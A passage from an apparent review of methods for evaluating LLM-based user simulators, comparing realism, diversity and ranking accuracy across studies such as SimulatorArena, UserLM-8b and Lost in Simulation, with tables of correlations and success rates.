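**Population statistics.** This test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the distributions of features such as the number of turns and the number of recommendations accepted. A value of 0 again means identical distributions. Two groups of real shoppers differed by less than 0.1 on all 11 features. With the good assistant, the statistic for the number of turns was 0.79 for the prompted simulator, 0.34 for the simulator with examples, and 0.62 for the fine-tuned one.

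The human-likeness score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the user's side of the conversation. It averaged 0.004 across the simulators, so none came close to passing as human, even those that did fairly well on the population statistics. A score this low can't help a developer choose between simulators, and adding it to an average would lower every simulator's result equally.

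The score also depends on the classifier's training data. When the researchers trained one with conversations from the prompted simulator only, it gave the fine-tuned simulator's conversations an average of 0.963, almost a perfect score. When they trained it on the fine-tuned simulator's conversations, the average was 0.000. A new simulator could therefore pass simply because the classifier wasn't trained on its quirks.

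Developers use simulators to test new assistants, so a simulator has to react plausibly to behaviour it hasn't encountered. To test this, the researchers gave the two data-based simulators only conversations with the good assistant and then paired them with the bad one. The table shows how much each simulator differed from real shoppers who used the bad assistant.

| | Prompted | With examples | Fine-tuned |
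|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Words written | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Preferences stated | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 |
| Recommendations accepted | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |

Google's April 2026 post on *ConvApparel* concludes that the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient, while the other two showed more frustration and rejected more products. The large gap in the number of turns fits the claim about patience, but the prompted simulator was the closest of the three to real shoppers on greetings and thanks.

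Which of the two data-based simulators is closer to people also depends on the assistant. With the good assistant, the simulator given examples was closer on seven of the 11 features and the fine-tuned one on three. With the unfamiliar bad assistant, the fine-tuned simulator was closer on eight. (These counts come from the paper's tables, which are clear, although its text reports the opposite in both cases.) Averaging the two conditions would hide this difference, which matters to anyone testing a new assistant.

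A simulator that is mildly annoyed with every assistant might match people who had the bad assistant as closely as one that reacted to it, so a close match doesn't prove a reaction. A stricter test would measure how much simulated shoppers change between the good assistant and the bad one, and compare that with the change in people. The researchers' charts do show such a change, but the frustration ratings came from an LLM judge and had a correlation of only 0.17 with participants' own reports. Outside human raters did no better, at 0.12, so the text of a conversation may not reveal much about how frustrated someone is.

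### When to require a minimum

A developer can set a minimum score for each criterion instead of averaging the scores. This is better when failing one criterion makes the test useless, however good the other scores are. A simulator that loses track of the item it is meant to buy can't test a shop assistant, even if every message sounds human. If the simulator includes no terse customers, the test can't show how the assistant treats them, no matter how realistic the talkative customers are.

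An average is better when the scores are several imperfect measurements of the same property, such as realism ratings from three judges, because some of their errors cancel out. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, lies between the two methods. It penalises uneven results without a fixed cutoff. In the invented example, it gives A 60.0 and B 62.4.

Setting a minimum for each measure can change which simulator is chosen. If a developer required at least 50 on each of the four behavioural parts of the User-Sim Index, only two of the 31 simulators would pass, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the best index but would fail on style. GPT-5 would also fail on style, but its score of 49.7 is just below the minimum and varies by more than five points depending on which group of participants it is compared with. Both DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5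 would pass if the minimum were 45.

The cutoff therefore needs a reason, and it is more practical to base it on what the test has to detect than on the difference between two groups of real users. That difference is a natural standard, but every simulator in *ConvApparel* would fail it, leaving the developer with none to use. If an assistant mishandles one in ten terse customers, for example, a developer needs 29 conversations with terse customers to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. In a test of 1,000 conversations, terse customers must then make up at least about 3%.

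Each additional minimum also makes it more likely that a good simulator will fail by chance. If a simulator has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of six minimums, it has only a 53% chance of meeting all six. Developers should set minimums only for the few criteria that are essential to their test, and repeat any measurement close to the cutoff.

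## Do realism and diversity scores predict a correct verdict on the assistant?

A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs a simulator that puts them in the same order as real users would. A developer who wants to know whether the assistant solves 80% of requests needs the simulator's success rate to match the real one, which is usually harder. Bernard and Balog state both requirements formally. If $M(A,U)$ is the performance of assistant $A$ with real users $U$, and $U^*$ stands for the simulated users, the same ranking requires that

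$$M(A_1,U) < M(A_2,U) \;\Rightarrow\; M(A_1,U^*) < M(A_2,U^*)$$

while agreement on the scores themselves requires, for some tolerance $\varepsilon$, that

$$|M(A,U) - M(A,U^*)| \le \varepsilon$$

In one paper's example, two assistants have success rates of 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators rank the assistants correctly, but the first would lead a developer to release the second assistant, which fails four in five real users.

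Simulator scores that are close to real-user scores don't guarantee the right order either. If each score can be off by up to $\varepsilon$, the order is guaranteed only when the assistants' real-user scores differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, assistants that score 0.60 and 0.68 with real users could score 0.65 and 0.63 with the simulator.

Bernard and Balog tested whether simulators that resemble real users also predict performance well. They used five sets of recorded dialogues, treating each set in turn as the real users and the simulators built from the other four as candidates. They ranked the candidates by resemblance and by how well they predicted performance, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. It was negative in six of ten comparisons. In one case, the simulator whose sequences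 of actions looked most like the real ones got the success rate wrong by 80 percentage points.

However, the experiment made such disagreements likely. Bernard and Balog used a formula to decide which dialogues were successful. It depended partly on the patience and attitude they had assigned to each simulator, but these traits don't seem to have affected what the simulated users did. The result shows that the two criteria can diverge, but not how often they do in practice.

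### Ranking tutors and writing assistants

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested the link with 107 crowdworkers, who had 909 conversations with nine assistants. In about half, the assistant tutored the user on a maths problem, and in the rest it helped write an email, a blog post or a piece of creative writing. The crowdworkers chose their own problems and topics and rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

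GPT-4o then played these users in eleven ways. The simplest version received only the task and some background. Others reasoned before each message, kept their messages within a length range, or received a profile drawn from the real conversation. A profile could cover the user's knowledge or preferences, writing style, interaction style (such as how often they ask for clarification), or all of these. A separate GPT-4o rater scored the assistant in each simulated conversation.

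The table shows seven of the eleven simulators. "Distance" is the gap between 50% and an LLM judge's accuracy at spotting the real user, so a smaller distance means a more realistic simulator. The other columns show the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings, first over 27 groups (each assistant at each difficulty level or with each type of document) and then over the nine assistants.

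| | Tutoring: distance | 27 groups | 9 assistants | Writing: distance | 27 groups | 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 17.8 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 34.9 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Reasoning | 12.8 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 38.0 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Reasoning, length range | 12.1 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 10.6 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Interaction style | 14.5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 24.3 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Full profile | 15.6 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 31.8 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
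| Writing style, length range | 5.1 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 13.6 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Interaction style, length range | 11.3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 6.8 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise that profiles raised the correlation over groups from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. But the simulator that sounded most human to the judge was not the best predictor over groups in either task. In tutoring, it predicted only slightly better than the simulator with no profile. In writing, giving the simulator only a length range worked as well as giving it the full profile.

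Realism still predicts accuracy somewhat. Across all eleven simulators, the rank correlation between realism on the judge's test and accuracy over the 27 groups is 0.69 for writing but only 0.25 for tutoring. If we instead measure realism by the judge's rating of interaction style, the correlations are 0.32 for writing and 0.56 for tutoring. The better predictor therefore depends on the task, and a developer with a new task wouldn't know in advance which realism score to use.

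Realism hardly mattered for ranking the nine tutors. Even the simplest simulator reached a correlation of 0.90, probably because the tutors differed so much, with average human ratings from 5.6 to 8.4. In writing, seven of the nine assistants had average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so their order may be largely due to chance, and no simulator's correlation exceeded 0.47. A developer comparing two similar versions of an assistant faces much the same problem.

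Some of the error comes from the rater. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing across the 27 groups. The best tutoring simulator reached 0.77, so a more realistic one could improve the result only slightly unless the rater improved too.

Dou and colleagues later used the best tutoring simulator to test a larger set of assistants. Six of the original ones appear in both tests in the same version, which makes it possible to compare scores as well as rankings:

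| | Rating, people | Rating, simulator | Correct answers, people (%) | Correct answers, simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | 66 | 76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 65 | 84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | 64 | 76 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | 70 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 50 | 46 |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | 79 | 51 |

Ratings from people and from simulated students put the six tutors in the same order, but they differ by up to a full point, and the gap between Claude and GPT-4o mini shrinks from 0.64 to 0.10. The percentages of correct answers put the tutors in different orders. People answered correctly most often with Phi-3 medium, the tutor they liked least, while simulated students did worse with it than with any other tutor except Llama. The problems weren't identical and only 33 of the human conversations with Phi-3 medium counted,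 so the individual percentages are rough.

Predicting what a single user will think is much harder, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.38 across individual conversations. But real users also disagree with each other. Of the 34 pairs of participants who had worked on the same maths problem with the same tutor, 85% gave different ratings.

### Search systems and longer projects

*SimEval-IR* (2026), a toolkit for simulated users of search engines, correlates several realism scores with how well each simulator ranks ten retrieval systems. The correlation was −0.43 for the divergence in click depth (how far down the results users click) and −0.40 for a distance between embeddings. Negative correlations are expected here because a smaller divergence or distance means more realism. The score from a classifier that tells real sessions from simulated ones had a correlation of 0.09, which was not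 significant.

Comparing populations was therefore more informative than asking whether a session looked real, but a correlation of −0.43 leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. A simulator's ability to recognise relevant results seems to matter more. Every simulator that used relevance reached a τ of at least 0.77, while one that used only a result's position did no better than chance on three of the four datasets.

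*AutoSim* gives a similar explanation for its own result. Its simulator's ranking of twelve conversational search systems had a τ of 0.66 with the ranking from NIST, the American standards institute that organises the underlying test. With so few systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 0.90. The paper attributes the agreement to the language model's ability to judge relevance and says that the persona makes the simulator behave like a user. Among the six systems closest in quality, τ was 0.33 on the 2023 data and 0.87 on the 2024 data.

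The newest direct evidence comes from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which tested six simulators on 351 real sessions from longer projects, where people and assistants built web apps, games and other products. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* ranked the assistants most accurately, but a different one, which the researchers built, most closely matched users both as a population and as individuals. The reference ranking was based on a model's labels of real users' reactions, so it may also contain errors.

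They also sabotaged a simulator in ten ways to see whether existing evaluation methods would give it lower scores. In one version, the simulated user favoured a particular assistant, excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. This changed the assistants' scores and ranks, but none of the four existing sets of measures detected it. The measures adapted from *SimulatorArena* detected six of the ten faults, and those adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. Some combined scores were better for simulated users instructed to accept broken work.

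Realism and diversity scores could both be excellent while the verdict on the assistant is wrong. For example, simulated customers who forgive one company's assistant but not another's can still sound human and be as varied as real customers. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose new measures that detected all ten faults, though they designed both the faults and the measures.

### Is a lower score more accurate?

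UserLM-8b is often presented as a more realistic and therefore more demanding user. To train it, Naous, Laban and colleagues used GPT-4o to summarise each of about 344,000 WildChat conversations as a general goal. They then fine-tuned the base model of Llama 3 8B to write each user message from the goal and the conversation so far, and to produce a stop marker where the real user had left. Starting from the post-trained version of Llama worked less well. A detector of AI-written text rated that version's messages 57% likely to be human on average, compared with 80% for the version trained from the base model.

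When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the user in the 65 maths and programming tasks described earlier, the score of the assistant, also GPT-4o, fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The researchers consider the lower figure a more realistic estimate. The results for each kind of task make that doubtful:

| | Maths, GPT-4o as user | Maths, UserLM-8b | Programming, GPT-4o as user | Programming, UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
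| Assistant's score (%) | 85 | 46 | 70 | 63 |
| Share of the goal revealed (%) | 97.1 | 76.5 | 79.1 | 76.6 |
| Runs with an added demand (%) | 0.5 | 40.2 | 1.1 | 45.5 |

The averages imply that only about 20 of the 65 tasks were maths problems, yet these problems account for about 70% of the fall. The assistant needed every piece of information to solve them, and UserLM-8b left out nearly a quarter of it.

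At least 23.5% of the maths conversations must have been incomplete, and probably more, since few users would leave out all the information. If the incomplete conversations lacked half of it on average, they would make up 47% of the total. An assistant that solved none of these and 85% of the rest would score 45%, almost exactly GPT-4o's score. Omissions alone could therefore explain the whole fall in the maths score.

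Real users omit things too, but this experiment encouraged omissions. UserLM-8b was trained on goals without details, but here it had to pass on exact numbers. The researchers also rejected any of its messages longer than 25 words, because long messages tended to reveal the whole problem at once. A real student may well paste in the whole text of a maths problem, and one who forgot a number would probably supply it when the answer looked wrong.

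Programming is the fairer comparison because both simulators revealed about the same share of the goal. The assistant's score fell by only 7 points there, and either more natural phrasing or the extra demands could explain the drop. No people did these tasks, so we can't tell which simulator's score was closer to what real users would produce. A low score isn't evidence that a simulator is accurate. On τ-bench, where people did take part, most prompted simulators made the test too easy, and all four trained ones, including UserLM-8b, made it too hard.

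### What an average hides

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria in *Lost in Simulation*. They ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, then chose three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, so the average success rate with simulated customers on these 18 tasks is 50%. Each participant did four of the tasks with the same assistant, and most groups had about 40 participants.

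The American participants spoke either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Calibration error is measured by the ECE, which the User-Sim Index also uses, and is calculated here over the six difficulty levels.

| | Success rate with people (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
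| AAVE, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The assistant's average success rate with the simulator is within a point of its success rate with speakers of Standard American English, but the simulator's errors at different levels of difficulty cancel out in that average. Across all American participants, the assistant succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on tasks it had never solved with the simulator, and in only 39.0% on tasks it had solved with the simulator 60% of the time.

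Chance probably exaggerates these gaps, because the same five runs seem to have been used both to sort the tasks and to score the simulator. An assistant that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, which would make the task appear impossible. But every group was compared with the same simulator scores on the same 18 tasks, so this can't readily explain why the simulator fits AAVE speakers so much worse.

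The difference in success between the two dialects remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. The oldest group of AAVE speakers had only 22 members, so its figure of 33.4% is less certain.

The assistant's measured success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Over all 115 shop tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Seshadri and colleagues note that the difference could come from the newer model's greater ability or from its having seen the tasks in training, and that they can't separate the two.

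Testing with simulated users can also point to the wrong cause of a failure. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones, where the user was usually at fault. Some of these people may have misread their instructions, which real customers don't have, so the human success rates may be too low, possibly by different amounts in different groups.

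One result in the study hints that realism can improve a verdict. The simulated customers used polite words in 39% of their messages, about twice as often as people did. Telling them to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulator had fitted worst. But the study didn't test a simulator that spoke AAVE, so it doesn't show that adding the missing dialect would reveal the gap.

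### Evidence from training assistants

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) judge a simulator by the assistant it helps to train. They trained copies of a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a prompted Qwen model and another was the same model fine-tuned on WildChat users. Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with pairs of the resulting assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn.

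The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the prompted simulator. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator won only 50.6% against the untrained assistant, so its training made no detectable difference to people. In automatic tests, giving the prompted simulator real opening messages or personas improved the trained assistants, but they still did worse than the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. A larger model helped the fine-tuned simulator but not the prompted one.

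These results are only indirect evidence about testing. In training, a simulator is useful if it puts the assistant in situations it can learn from, and its scores can all be 20 points too low as long as the right replies still score higher. A test measures a fixed assistant, so the score itself needs to be accurate. Fine-tuning also changed both the realism and the diversity of the simulated users, so the study can't show which of the two helped.

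But Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with, and those scores can be compared with people's choices. LLM judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with prompted simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
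| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

With the prompted simulator, the two trained assistants score almost the same, although people preferred one of them. The two fine-tuned simulators, which are more realistic, correctly rank the preferred assistant higher. But with all three simulators, one of the trained assistants scores 12 to 20 points above the untrained assistant, although people couldn't tell those two apart. The automatic test used broader tasks than the user study, which could explain part of the disagreement.

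### Simulators that rate the assistant themselves

A simulator can also rate the assistant itself. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma models to write a private assessment before each user message, including a rating of the assistant from 1 to 5. They then had these simulators read the conversations from *SimulatorArena* and compared the simulators' average ratings with the participants' ratings.

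| | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.295 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.343 | 0.383 |

Training improved the rank correlation at every model size, though the difference wasn't significant for the largest model. The trained simulators also wrote more realistically. But correlation and realism moved in opposite directions when the 12B model wrote more in its assessment. When it wrote only a rating, its correlation with reference ratings was 0.447 and its realism score was 0.80. When it also wrote thoughts and reactions, the correlation fell slightly to 0.426 and realism rose to 0.86.

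A prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation with these reference ratings, 0.490, despite a realism score of only 0.64. But the reference ratings also came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the correlation may only show that the model's ratings are consistent with each other. It is not strong evidence that an unrealistic simulator can evaluate an assistant better than a realistic one. The *SimulatorArena* ratings came from people, but no result is reported for Gemini on them.

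### Which decisions depend on realism, and which on diversity?

If two assistants are far apart in quality, a developer can probably rank them without a very realistic or diverse simulator. Suppose a share $p_g$ of users are of kind $g$, and assistants A and B succeed with them at rates $a_g$ and $b_g$. The overall difference between the assistants is

$$\sum_g p_g\,(a_g - b_g)$$

If one assistant is better than another with every kind of user, any mixture of users will rank them correctly, and so will a simulator that plays only one kind. This may be why such crude simulators could rank the nine maths tutors.

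The diversity of simulated users can determine which of two assistants ranks higher when each is better with different users. Suppose A succeeds with 80% of patient users and 40% of vague ones, while B succeeds with 70% and 65%. If 40% of real users are vague and the rest are patient, B has the higher overall success rate, 68% to 64%. Testing with only patient simulated users would rank A higher, even if each one sounded human.

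Realism matters more for predicting a success rate, or for testing how an assistant handles the way people reveal what they want. The relevant part of realism is behaviour, such as what users leave out and whether they accept bad work. Tone probably matters less. In *SimulatorArena*, a profile of the user's writing style alone hardly improved the predictions for either task.

Diversity matters more for rare failures and fairness between groups, but an overall score won't show its benefit. In *Lost in Simulation*, the success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for AAVE speakers. A population with 90% of the first group and 10% of the second would average 49.5%, only about a point below the first group's rate. The developer therefore has to report each group separately and simulate enough users in each. Detecting the difference between these two rates with 80%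 power takes about 600 independent conversations in total if the groups are equally large, but about 1,700 if AAVE speakers make up 10%.

None of these studies varied the diversity of simulated users while holding realism constant and then checked the ranking of assistants against real users. MirrorBench's vocabulary scores haven't been tested this way either. It is also unknown whether simulating a particular dialect or age group would reproduce that group's success rates. *Lost in Simulation* used only one assistant, so it can't show whether different groups would rank assistants differently. Testing that would require several assistants and enough people from each group to rank the assistants separately for each group.
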